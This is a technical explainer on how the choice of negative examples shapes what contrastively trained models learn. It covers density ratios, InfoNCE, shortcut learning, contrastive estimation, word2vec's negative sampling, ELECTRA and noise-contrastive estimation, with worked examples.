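# How the choice of negative examples decides what a contrastively trained model learns

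## What a classifier learns when it is trained against negatives

Contrastive training is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model to tell real examples apart from examples of some other kind. Its appeal is largely practical, because real text, photographs and program code exist in bulk, and a computer can collect or generate the contrasting examples without anyone labelling them by hand. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) describes the principle as learning the difference between the data of interest and some reference data, and says that much of the creative work lies in choosing the reference data.

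Practitioners call the real examples positives and the contrasting ones negatives. They draw the negatives from a probability distribution called the noise distribution, though the "noise" may be highly structured. When a rule or another model makes each negative by damaging a real example, that procedure is called the corruption process.

Suppose a town library wants a program that catches false statements in its public notices. For positives, it has thousands of genuine notices, such as "The library opens at nine on Mondays". For negatives, it could string random words together, use notices from libraries in other towns, or write a script that alters its own notices. The script might shuffle the words or change the day, producing "The library opens at nine on Sundays".

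The intended concept, the property the library wants the classifier to respond to, is truth. The training set contains only notices, each with one of two labels, so the classifier can learn any regularity that predicts the label. Checking grammar is enough when the negatives have shuffled words. When they have swapped days, the classifier may need information about the opening hours, unless the script writes "sundays" without its capital letter. The missing capital is an artefact, a feature that marks an example as a product of the corruption process but isn't part of the intended concept. A classifier that relies on lower-case weekdays has learned a shortcut, a rule that solves the training task by using some feature other than the intended concept.

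### The ideal score is a density ratio

How far the negatives determine the result follows from a short calculation. Write p_data(x) for the probability of an example x among the positives and p_neg(x) for its probability among the negatives, and let π be the share of positives in the training set. The classifier outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is a positive. Under the usual log loss it pays −log D(x) when x is a positive and −log(1 − D(x)) when x is a negative. With unlimited data, one particular x contributes on average

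−a log D(x) − b log(1 − D(x)), where a = π p_data(x) and b = (1 − π) p_neg(x).

A classifier flexible enough to set D(x) independently for every x can minimise each of these terms separately. The derivative with respect to D, −a/D + b/(1 − D), is zero when a(1 − D) = bD, so the best output is D(x) = a/(a + b). Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) used this pointwise argument in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for a system whose negatives come from a second network that learns to imitate the data. When the two classes are equally common, their optimum is p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_neg(x)).

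A logistic classifier computes a score s(x), which can be any number, and converts it to a probability by D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Turning that around gives s = log(D/(1 − D)), and putting in the optimum gives

s(x) = log p_data(x) − log p_neg(x) + log(π/(1 − π)).

The last term depends only on the class proportions. With ν negatives for each positive it equals −log ν, and it moves every score by the same amount without changing their order. Gutmann and colleagues build ν into the loss so that the constant disappears from the score altogether. What remains is the logarithm of the density ratio p_data(x)/p_neg(x), which measures how much more probable an example is under the real data than under the negatives. (Anyone who knows p_neg can multiply it back in and recover the full distribution of the data.)

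Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* that for many losses, not only log loss, the best classifier is a simple function of the same ratio. They call the noise distribution the method's most significant "hyperparameter", a setting the developer fixes before training.

### Picking one match out of many

Many contrastive systems do not judge examples one at a time. They receive a context c, such as a search query or the first second of a recording, together with a set of candidates of which exactly one truly belongs to it. The standard loss for this arrangement is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. If x_1 is the true match, x_2 to x_N are negatives and s(x, c) is the model's score for a pair, the loss is the average of

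−log ( e^s(x_1, c) / ( e^s(x_1, c) + e^s(x_2, c) + … + e^s(x_N, c) ) ).

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct candidate, so this is ordinary classification with N possible answers.

To find the optimum, suppose the true match comes from p(x|c) and each negative comes independently from q(x|c). After a shuffle, the probability that candidate i is the match is proportional to p(x_i|c) times the product of q(x_l|c) over all the other candidates. Dividing by the product of q over the whole set leaves p(x_i|c)/q(x_i|c). The model's fractions reproduce these probabilities when

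s(x, c) = log p(x|c) − log q(x|c) + k(c),

where k(c) can be anything that does not depend on x. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove the converse as well: the loss reaches its minimum only if the exponentiated score is proportional to the density ratio. The number of negatives does not appear in the formula. In the ideal case, what matters is which distribution they come from.

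The free term k(c) arises because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the fractions unchanged. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, show that this is an advantage when the aim is to estimate how probable each candidate is in its context. In the ranking form, each context's normalising constant cancels. A yes-or-no classifier for the same job must also get every context's constant right, and in language modelling, where the context is the preceding words, there are vastly more contexts than parameters to fit them.

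Scores from different contexts, however, are not comparable. A document that scores 7 for one query may be no better a match than a document that scores 4 for another. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), a paper on training agents to reach goals safely, has to correct for this because it compares candidate actions, each of which is part of a different context. It subtracts from each score the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over the negatives, which removes k(c). Ryu and colleagues instead add an extra answer, "none of these is the match", which fixes the scale during training. This made their ratios more accurate, but it did not make the learned features more useful for other tasks.

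The InfoNCE calculation is valid only if the negatives are independent of the positive given the context. Corrupted copies of the positive violate this condition. If a set contains a sentence and a corrupted version of it, the ideal comparison also depends on how likely the corruption process is to turn each candidate into the other. The yes-or-no classifier does not have this complication, because its loss is a sum over individual examples.

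### What cancels and what counts

In both formulas, the score depends on differences in frequency between positives and negatives. If a property is equally common in both sets, and unrelated to the other properties in either set, its factor in the density ratio is 1 and it contributes log 1 = 0 to the score, however important it is to people.

For example, suppose real sentences are fluent with probability 0.95 and true with probability 0.90, while a corruption process produces sentences that are fluent with probability 0.10 and true with probability 0.05. The two properties are independent within each set, and the sets are the same size. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of each kind of sentence in each set. The ideal output for each kind is its share of the real set divided by the sum of its shares of both sets. The last column repeats the calculation for a gentler corruption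 process, whose sentences are fluent with probability 0.95, like real ones, but still true with probability only 0.05.

| Kind of sentence | Share of real sentences | Share of corrupted sentences | Ideal output | Ideal output with fluent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and true | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fluent and false | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Clumsy and true | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
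| Clumsy and false | 0.005 | 0.855 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With the crude negatives, a fluent falsehood and a clumsy truth both score exactly 0.5. On a log scale, fluency adds log(0.95/0.10), about 2.25, and falsehood subtracts the same amount. The classifier still ranks true sentences above false ones when both are fluent, but the corruption process determines how much weight it gives truth relative to fluency. If the real sentences stay the same and the negatives are made equally fluent, fluency no longer affects the score, so the fluent falsehood falls to about 0.10 and the clumsy truth rises to about 0.95.

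Accuracy would not have revealed any of this. On the crude training set, a classifier that uses only fluency, one that uses only truth, and the ideal classifier, which uses both, each label 92.5 percent of sentences correctly. The ideal classifier for the fluent negatives also reaches 92.5 percent on its own training set.

The speech experiments of van den Oord and colleagues seem to show the same effect in a real system. Their model was given short stretches of recorded speech from 251 speakers and learned to pick out which later snippet followed. They then trained a linear classifier on the model's features to recognise 41 speech sounds. Its accuracy was 57.3 percent when the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6 percent when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. The density ratio suggests that this is because the model can reject a snippet in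 a different voice by the voice alone, whereas negatives in the same voice differ only in what the person is saying. When snippets from the current recording could also serve as negatives, the gap almost closed, with 64.6 percent for mixed speakers and 65.5 for the same speaker. This fits the explanation, because those snippets share the speaker in both conditions. The paper reports one figure per condition, without repeated runs, so the 0.9-point gap may be noise, though the 7.3-point gap is less likely to be.

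### Three reasons for missing the intended concept

A classifier trained this way can score well in training and still fail at its intended task. This can happen for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

The density ratio itself may depend on an artefact of how the negatives were made. Suppose the library's script leaves a lower-case weekday in every negative, and no genuine notice has one. Suppose also that a few genuine notices are wrong because a member of staff typed the wrong day. These notices have no lower-case weekday, so p_neg is zero for them and the ideal classifier gives them an output of 1. It therefore accepts the errors the library wanted to catch. Because this is the correct solution to the training task, more data of the same kind or a larger model cannot help, and the library has to change its negatives.

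Ordinary classification has the same problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so using the hospital to predict the diagnosis lowered the training loss. The detector did surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

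When two features coincide in training, however, nothing in the data favours one over the other. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task perfectly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would use shape, but a standard fully connected network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched the category. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in the picture. When several rules fit the examples, the model's design and training procedure determine which one it learns. One way to fix this through the data is to add examples in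 which the features don't coincide, such as a star at the top left.

The loss does not constrain the classifier's output on inputs that appear in neither training set. If p_data(x) and p_neg(x) are both zero, the ratio is 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the classifier need not be defined outside the two sets. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), which works through the same derivation, describes points that training never visits as having "undefined behavior". A real classifier still returns a number for such an input, often a confident one, but that number depends on how the model happens to extrapolate. If the scripts only swap days, and no genuine notice misleads by leaving out a holiday closure, then a library notice that does so would be such an input.

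The distinction between coinciding features and unseen inputs is blurry, since a star at the top left also appears in neither training set. But its shape and position are both familiar and only the combination is new, so a developer who suspects the coincidence can construct the missing examples. To construct examples of a wholly new kind of input, someone first has to think of it.

### Why training settles on the easier feature

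The discussion so far has concerned the ideal classifier. Real classifiers are trained by gradient descent, which changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this training can produce a classifier that relies on a shortcut, even when another feature in the data predicts the label perfectly and the ideal classifier would ignore the shortcut.

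In their main experiment, each example is a list of 300 numbers. One always equals the label, +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large but agrees with the label in only 90 percent of training examples. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, on 1,000 examples. It reached 100 percent accuracy in training but less than 40 percent on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. The final loss was around one billionth, so training had not got stuck.

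The model relies on the shortcut because gradient training on log loss, once it can separate the classes perfectly, moves toward the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the score multiplied by the true label. Reaching a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the perfect feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, which is ten times as large. The shortcut gets about 100 of the training examples wrong, but the model can fit those exceptions with small weights on the 298 noise numbers. Using the shortcut and the noise together takes less total weight than using the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability when the shortcut is reliable and large enough and there are enough noise numbers. The test result supports this explanation, with accuracy of about 90 percent where the shortcut held and about 30 percent where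 it did not.

"Easier" therefore has a fairly precise meaning in this setting: an easier feature reaches the required margin with smaller weights. The linear setting is artificial, and the factor of ten imitates earlier findings that networks typically learn shortcut features first. The effect also appeared in the same paper's experiments with neural networks, but it is not inevitable. Losses that push all margins toward one common value, instead of letting them grow without limit, reduced shortcut use on several vision and language tasks.

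The fluency example shows how the same thing could happen with text. If fluency is easier for a network to learn than truth, the network can reach 92.5 percent accuracy from fluency alone. Learning truth as well would still lower the average log loss from about 0.26 to 0.13, but accuracy would not change, so a developer watching accuracy might stop training there. Gutmann and colleagues make the general point that when two distributions are very different, a classifier can easily tell them apart without learning much about the structure of the data.

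### Hard negatives, false negatives and natural errors

The usual response is to make the task harder by using more hard negatives, which are negatives that the current model has difficulty telling from positives. For a model that relies on fluency, a fluent falsehood is a hard negative. Because the definition depends on the current model, which negatives are hard changes as the model improves. Using more hard negatives also changes the noise distribution, and therefore the density ratio, as the last column of the table shows.

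Hard negatives can include false negatives, which are correct matches or good outputs used as negatives. In document search, developers often take as negatives the passages that a search system ranks highly for a query but nobody has marked as relevant. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, explain that many of these passages are relevant but unlabelled. If a share ε of the negatives were positives picked at random, the density ratio could be at most 1/ε, so with ε = 0.1 and equal classes the ideal output could not exceed about 0.91. The scores would keep their order in that case, but mined false negatives are concentrated among the best unlabelled matches, so training on them can push a good answer's score below a mediocre one's.

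A hard positive is an example altered the way a negative is, but without changing its meaning, and so its correct label, such as "On Mondays the library opens at nine". Hard positives prevent a classifier from succeeding just by detecting alteration, which it could do if every altered notice in the training set were false.

Natural errors are mistakes that a person or a model made unintentionally, and they matter most in testing. A classifier that detects errors by looking for lower-case weekdays does well on a test set made by the same script as its training data, but misses a wrong day that a librarian typed. Another check is the blind baseline, a classifier that lacks the input needed to apply the intended concept, such as a caption checker that isn't given the picture. If it still succeeds, the data contain a shortcut.

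## Learning grammar and word meaning from corrupted text

Between 2005 and 2020, researchers in natural language processing used corrupted text to teach models parts of speech, word meanings and general-purpose representations of sentences. They used very different negatives for these tasks, from sentences with two words swapped to replacement words proposed by a language model.

### Contrasting a sentence with altered copies of itself

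Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. In *Contrastive Estimation*, Smith and Eisner (2005) wanted to train a program to do this using only unlabelled text and a dictionary of the tags each word can take. The dictionary would show that "book" can be a noun or a verb, but not which one it is in a given sentence.

The standard method was expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden tags with the current model and refitting the model to those estimates. EM makes the observed sentences more probable. Since all probabilities must sum to one, the extra probability has to come from somewhere, and in EM it comes from every other possible sentence. Contrastive estimation lets the designer choose the source. For each observed sentence x, the designer defines a neighbourhood N(x), which contains x and a set of altered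 versions, and training maximises the sum over all sentences of

log ( Σ_y e^s(x, y) / Σ_x′ Σ_y e^s(x′, y) ).

Here y ranges over the possible tag sequences and x′ over the sentences in N(x). The score s(x, y) sums one weight for each pairing of a word with a tag and one for each three consecutive tags. The fraction is the probability of the observed sentence given that some member of its neighbourhood occurred. If the neighbourhood contains every possible sentence, this is what EM maximises.

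The training text is untagged, so the model can learn tags only to the extent that they help explain why the writer produced x and not one of its neighbours. Smith and Eisner tested five neighbourhoods on 12,000 to 96,000 words from the *Wall Street Journal*, with a complete dictionary that allowed an average of 2.3 tags per word. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous words each model tagged correctly.

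| Negatives for each sentence | What can distinguish the original | 12,000 words | 96,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word sequence of the same length | Choice and order of words | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | Order of words | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| One word deleted, or one pair swapped | Order, missing words, length | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| One word deleted | Missing words, length | 55.4 | 59.9 |
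| A run of words deleted | Missing words, length | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| All other sentences (EM) | Anything | 49.5 | 60.9 |
| No training, random choice of tag | | 35.2 | 35.1 |

EM did not catch up with more text. On 1.1 million words it reached only 66.6 percent, or 70.0 with a better search procedure.

Not all of the advantage over EM comes from the negatives, however. The same-length neighbourhood optimises nearly the same thing as EM, yet it scored 18 points higher on the largest dataset. Smith and Eisner trained an ordinary probability model with EM but let the weights of their contrastive models take any value, and this or some other difference in training must account for part of the gap. Comparisons between neighbourhoods are more reliable because those models had the same form, but small differences still mean little. The swap model's score fell from 78.1 to 74.7 percent when the data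 doubled from 48,000 to 96,000 words, but it would have scored 79.0 with the best smoothing setting (a limit on the size of the weights). The difference of about 15 points between swapping and deleting is too large to attribute to smoothing.

### Why swaps taught more than deletions

Smith and Eisner compare deleting a word with swapping two neighbouring words, using the sentence "Natural language is a delicate thing". Deleting one of its six words leaves a grammatical sentence in two cases, "Language is a delicate thing" and "Natural language is a thing". These are false negatives because they are acceptable English. Swapping any two neighbouring words in the example never gives a normal English sentence. Smith and Eisner conclude that deletion often does too little damage, and that a writer's reasons for keeping a word have little to do with the usual parts of speech.

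The formula also lets the model use length as a shortcut, because a sentence is always longer than a copy with a word missing. Suppose the model starts by scoring a six-word sentence and its six shortened copies equally, and training then adds 5 to the weight of every word under every tag. The original's score rises by 30 and each copy's by 25, so the probability of the original rises from 0.14 to 0.96, though the model has learned nothing about grammar. Smoothing discourages large weights, but raising all the weights together still favours the original. This would also explain why the neighbourhood that combines deletions with swaps did well: the model can reject the deletions by length, but it still needs word order to reject the swaps.

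When the negatives are made only by swaps, every sentence in a neighbourhood contains the same words. If training adds the same amount to a word's weight under all of its tags, every sentence's score changes equally and the amount cancels, just as a property equally common in positives and negatives drops out of a density ratio. The model can therefore favour the original only through the order of its tags.

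Same-length negatives do not have this effect because they contain different words, so the model can also succeed by learning which words are common. Smith and Eisner exposed this weakness by removing rare words from the dictionary, which allowed those words to take any tag. They used 24,000 words of text and 17 broad tags, and this time scored all words, ambiguous or not. With the full dictionary, the same-length model scored 87.8 percent and the swap model 90.4. When the dictionary listed only words that occurred at least three times, the same-length model scored 62.8, the swap model 71.7, and EM 66.5.

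Smith and Eisner then gave the models information about spelling, such as word endings and capital letters. The swap model recovered to 78.4 percent, and would have reached 89.5 percent with the best smoothing setting. The same-length model reached 73.2 percent, and would have reached only 73.6 percent with its best setting. Smith and Eisner also found that the same-length model's word frequencies for each tag were closer than the swap model's to those in hand-tagged text, but this accuracy was of little use for tagging.

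### From tags to grammar, and from harmless to severe corruptions

Smith (2006), in *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure*, applied contrastive estimation to grammar induction, in which a program works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. The input was sequences of at most ten part-of-speech tags. His best systems, which used contrastive estimation, one of two new search methods, or both, raised the share of correct links from 41.6 to 66.7 percent in English and from 42.5 to 71.8 percent in Portuguese. In Turkish the best system reached 62.4 percent, barely above the 61.8 percent from a fixed left-branching rule. For most of the six languages tested, the best system combined a new training objective with a new search method, so these gains do not measure how much the negative examples contributed. Smith also used annotated sentences to choose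 among the trained models, and choosing without them gave far worse results.

Contrastive estimation treats every altered sentence in a neighbourhood alike, whether the alteration ruined the sentence or left it good. *Weakly-Supervised Learning with Cost-Augmented Contrastive Estimation* (Gimpel and Bansal, 2014) added a cost to the score of each altered sentence during training. The cost counted the pairs of neighbouring words that were not in the original. In a second version, each new pair counted for more if a simple language model gave its second word a low probability after the first. Training therefore has to push the score of a badly damaged sentence down further than that of a harmlessly altered one.

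Gimpel and Bansal tested the surprise-weighted cost on Danish, Dutch, Portuguese, Slovene and Swedish, without any dictionary. The model sorted words into 12 unnamed groups, and they matched each group to the true tag that gave the highest accuracy. The surprise-weighted cost raised average accuracy from 61.8 to 62.8 percent when the negatives were single swaps, and from 51.3 to 53.9 percent when they were ten random shuffles of the sentence. Gimpel and Bansal also penalised tag sequences that are rare in 11 other languages, such as a determiner followed by a conjunction. With both changes and a vote among four models, accuracy reached 64.3 percent.

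Swaps beat shuffles by about ten points, a bigger difference than any of these refinements made. The shuffle model without costs scored 50.9 percent, hardly better than EM. This is probably because a shuffled sentence is wrong in so many places that a model can reject it without learning much about any one of them, whereas rejecting a single swap requires learning how two particular words fit with the words around them. The swap and shuffle neighbourhoods also differ in size, which may explain part of the gap. How much a swap damages a sentence also depends on the language, and Gimpel and Bansal expect swaps to work best where word order is fairly rigid.

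### What word2vec's negatives subtract

Word2vec, the software that popularized word embeddings, does not use word order. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained it to tell which words occur near each other. Each positive pairs a word c from the text with a word w found within a few places of it. For each positive, the program makes k negatives by keeping c and replacing w with a word drawn from a noise distribution q(w), which does not depend on c or the rest of the sentence. Every word has one embedding for its role as c and another for its role as w, and the score s(w, c) is the dot product of c's embedding and w's embedding in those roles.

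To predict w directly, a model has to compare w's score with that of every other word in the vocabulary, which Mikolov and colleagues put at 100,000 to 10 million words. They wanted to avoid this calculation, and negative sampling needs only k comparisons. They recommend a k between 5 and 20 for small datasets and between 2 and 5 for large ones.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure estimates. Word2vec is a yes-or-no classifier with k negatives for each positive, so its best score is the log density ratio minus log k. Real text produces the pair (w, c) with probability p(w, c), and the noise produces it with probability p(c) q(w). The density ratio is therefore p(w, c)/(p(c) q(w)), which equals p(w|c)/q(w), and the best score is

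s(w, c) = log p(w|c) − log(k q(w)).

If the noise distribution is simply how often each word occurs, then q(w) = p(w) and the score becomes

s(w, c) = log ( p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ) − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Linguists were using PMI long before word2vec.

Suppose that "Paris" makes up 0.0001 of all words but 0.01 of the words near "France", while "the" makes up 0.05 of all words and 0.06 of those near "France". If negatives are drawn by word frequency, words are ranked by PMI, which is log 100, or 4.6, for "Paris" and log 1.2, or 0.2, for "the". Now suppose that, with the same text and model, the noise picks every word in the vocabulary equally often. The term log q(w) is then the same for all words, so the ranking depends only on p(w|c), and "the" ranks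 above "Paris" by log 6, or 1.8. Word2vec links "France" with "Paris" because drawing negatives by frequency corrects for how common each word is overall.

### How close real embeddings come to the formula

The derivation assumes that the score of each pair can vary freely, which would require very long embeddings. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. Even with 1,000 numbers per word, the training objective ended 6 to 7 percent away from its best possible value. When embeddings are too short to fit every score, training fits the frequent pairs more closely than the rare ones.

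To test the theory, Levy and Goldberg calculated PMI directly from word counts instead of training a neural network, then subtracted log k and replaced negative values with zero. The resulting representations did better than word2vec's on two tests of word similarity and on one of two tests of analogies. When they compressed the table of PMI values into short embeddings, these were at least as good as word2vec's for similarity but worse for analogies, possibly because the compression gave rare and frequent pairs equal weight. The density ratio therefore explains most of what word2vec learns, but not everything that makes its embeddings useful.

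Theory and practice also differ on the number of negatives, k. In the formula, changing k only shifts every score by the same amount. But when Mikolov and colleagues tested analogies between phrases (Montreal is to the Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to what?), raising k from 5 to 15 increased accuracy from 27 to 42 percent in a model that skipped many occurrences of very common words. In their test of single-word analogies, the same change made a difference of only one or two percentage points.

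### The power of 0.75

Mikolov and colleagues did not in fact draw negatives in proportion to word frequency. They raised each frequency to the power 0.75 and rescaled, so that q(w) = p(w)^0.75 / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting this into the formula gives

s(w, c) = PMI(w, c) + 0.25 log p(w) + log Z − log k.

The last two terms are the same for every word, but 0.25 log p(w) increases with the word's frequency. It is 0.25 × log 10,000, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), higher for a word of frequency 0.01 than for one of frequency 0.000001. If the two words have the same PMI with "France", the common one scores higher, by as much as if its density ratio were ten times as large.

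This helps with rare words, for which PMI is unreliable. Suppose a name occurs five times in a billion words, always next to "France", which itself occurs 100,000 times. Counting one neighbour per word, the name's PMI with "France" is log 10,000, or 9.2. This is twice the PMI of "Paris", but is based on only five occurrences. The power of 0.75 reduces the gap from 4.6 nats to 2.1. *IMAGINATOR* (2023), a paper on joint embeddings of words and images, explains that the smoothed noise draws rare words more often, which lowers their scores and counteracts PMI's bias towards them.

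The value 0.75 has no theoretical basis. Mikolov and colleagues write that it clearly beat sampling words by plain frequency or with equal probability on every task they tried, but they give no figures. Levy and Goldberg found it only somewhat better, and only on some tests of meaning. *Improving Word Representations* (2019), which proposes a different noise distribution, notes that developers choose the power by trial and error and may need to change it from one application to another.

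### Replacement words from a language model

A model that reads the whole sentence can easily detect replacement words chosen without regard to context. In "The library opens at nine on Mondays", sampling words by frequency might replace "nine" with "of", which the model can reject using simple grammar. A language model would more likely propose "ten" or "noon".

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, create negatives by corrupting text. They hide about 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage, and a small language model, the generator, fills each gap with a token drawn from its own predictions. A second network, the discriminator, then judges whether each token in the passage is original or a replacement. If the generator happens to restore the original token, it counts as original. After training, the developers discard the generator and adapt the discriminator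 to other tasks. Clark and colleagues compare the method to a greatly scaled-up form of word2vec's negative sampling that draws negatives from a learned generator instead of from word frequencies.

Clark and colleagues found that generators between a quarter and a half of the discriminator's size worked best, although a larger, stronger generator should produce harder negatives. All the models in this comparison trained for the same number of steps, which if anything favoured the larger generators, since each of their steps used more computation. Clark and colleagues suggest that a strong generator makes the task too hard, and that the discriminator may spend much of its capacity modelling the generator instead of the language.

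A calculation with an ideal discriminator supports this. Take a single position, and suppose that the rest of the passage is intact. Let p be the probability of a token there in real text and g its probability under the generator. The token appears as an original with probability 0.85p + 0.15gp, where the second part covers lucky guesses, and as a replacement with probability 0.15g(1 − p). The ideal output, the probability that the token is original, is therefore

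(0.85p + 0.15gp) / (0.85p + 0.15g).

Suppose a token is implausible in its context, with p = 0.0001, but a weak generator proposes it with probability g = 0.01. The ideal output is then about 0.05, so the discriminator can learn to reject the token. If the generator matches real text perfectly, g equals p and the output simplifies to 0.85 + 0.15p. The implausible token now gets 0.85, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.88. The scores still rise with plausibility, but only slightly, because the implausible token is no more common among the replacements than in real text. Many replacements also produce perfectly good sentences. If the generator changes "nine" to "ten" in "The library opens at nine on Mondays", the discriminator can't detect the change from the sentence alone.

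Other attempts at stronger negatives did no better. Clark and colleagues tried training the generator to fool the discriminator. This generator predicted hidden tokens with 58 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for the ordinary one, and it put most of its probability on a single token, so its replacements had little variety. They also tried training the generator first and the discriminator afterwards. Unless the discriminator started from a copy of the generator's weights, it sometimes learned only to answer "original", the more common label. Training both together avoids this problem because the generator starts weak and its replacements become harder to detect as the discriminator improves.

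*Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA* (2021) repeated the experiment with the smallest version of the model. The discriminator collapsed after 10,000 steps when the generator was half its size, three quarters of its size or equally large. Clark and colleagues' recommended range had included half the size, so the safe range seems to depend on the model and the details of training.

### What later pre-training kept and dropped

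ELECTRA learned more efficiently than BERT, an earlier Google model that learns by restoring hidden words. On GLUE, a collection of tests of English understanding, the small version of ELECTRA scored 79.9 and a comparable version of BERT scored 75.1. The plausible negatives were only part of the reason. At a larger size, BERT scored 82.2 and ELECTRA 85.0, but ELECTRA's score dropped to 82.4 when Clark and colleagues trained it only on the 15 percent of positions that the generator had filled. A model given the same replacements but trained to predict the original token at every position, instead of judging whether each token was original, scored 84.3. Most of the gain therefore came from learning at every position, and judging tokens instead of predicting them added only 0.7 points.

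Some later models kept ELECTRA's task, including the multilingual *XLM-E* (2021), although running two networks requires more parameters and more computation per step than filling gaps with one. BERT and its successors also replaced word2vec's single embedding per word. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) explains that such models usually give a word a different embedding in each context, so the noun in "a book on a shelf" and the verb in "book a room" no longer share an embedding.

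Today's large language models learn in pre-training to predict the next token, and at each position they compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Mikolov and colleagues had found that this full comparison required too much computation. Because it uses every other token as a negative example, developers no longer have to choose a noise distribution for this stage of training.

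## Fitting a probability distribution by telling data from noise

A language model can compare each token with every other because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody can list all possible photographs, so it is hard to fit a probability distribution to them. Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen proposed noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) in 2010 to get around this problem, and gave a fuller account in 2012. NCE fits the distribution by training a classifier to tell data from noise whose distribution is known exactly.

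When the noise distribution is known, multiplying the density ratio by the noise density gives the density of the data. The choice of noise therefore doesn't affect the result with unlimited data, but it can determine whether the fit is good with limited data and ordinary training.

### The normalising constant as a parameter

A probability density must add up to 1 over all possible inputs. An unnormalised model φ(x; θ) is often easier to write down. It is a positive function, such as the exponential of a neural network's output, with adjustable parameters θ. Dividing φ by its total over all inputs, the normalising constant Z(θ), turns it into a density. Gutmann and colleagues note that computing this total numerically often takes too much computation with as few as four or five dimensions.

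Their example of a bell curve shows why Z matters. The unnormalised model φ is exp(−x²/(2σ²)), and Z is √(2πσ²). Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Without Z, a larger σ raises φ at every data point, so the best fit is an infinitely wide curve whatever the data are. Replacing log Z with a free parameter c also fails, because lowering c makes every observation look more probable, without limit.

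NCE does treat c as a free parameter, but fits it with a classifier. For noise with density q(x), and as many noise samples as data, the classifier's score is

s(x) = log φ(x; θ) − c − log q(x).

Training adjusts θ and c together to minimise the log loss. Since the ideal score is log p_data(x) − log q(x), the best fit has φ(x; θ)e^(−c) = p_data(x), which makes c equal to log Z. The noise keeps c from running away, because lowering c also raises the scores of noise samples. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to c to zero gives

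average of 1 − D(x) over the data = average of D(x) over the noise,

where D(x) is again the estimated probability that x is real. If c is too low, the right side is too large, and training raises c.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved, and Lee and colleagues restate, that with unlimited data the loss has a single minimum, at the true parameters and the true constant. This holds as long as the model family includes the data distribution and the noise can produce everything the data can. Noise drawn from either a wide or a narrow bell curve meets the second condition.

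The guarantee rules out bias, an error that would remain however much data the developer collected. It doesn't limit variance, the scatter of estimates from one finite dataset to another, or optimisation error, which arises when training stops short of the minimum. The choice of noise can make both very large.

### Perfect classification with the wrong ratio

Take data from a standard bell curve in d dimensions, N(0, I), and noise from one that is three times as wide, N(0, 9I). A common measure of how far apart they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log density ratio over the data. Here it is

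KL(data‖noise) = d (log 3 + 1/18 − 1/2) ≈ 0.654d,

or 6.5 nats in 10 dimensions and 65 in 100. The ideal score is d log 3 − (4/9)|x|², where |x|² is the squared distance of x from the centre. The classifier needs only this distance, and calls x real when |x|² is below about 2.47d.

| | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance, data | 10 | 100 |
| Average squared distance, noise | 90 | 900 |
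| Boundary between "real" and "noise" | 25 | 247 |
| Mistakes by the ideal classifier | About 1 percent | Fewer than one in a trillion |
| Density ratio at a typical data point | About 700 | About 3 × 10²⁸ |

Suppose that in 100 dimensions the fitted model has twice the correct variance, N(0, 2I). Its boundary moves to 387, which is still far from nearly all the data and nearly all the noise. Given 10,000 samples of each, both this classifier and the correct one would almost certainly label every sample correctly, with an average loss below one billionth. Yet the wrong model gives a typical data point a probability density about 16,000 times too low.

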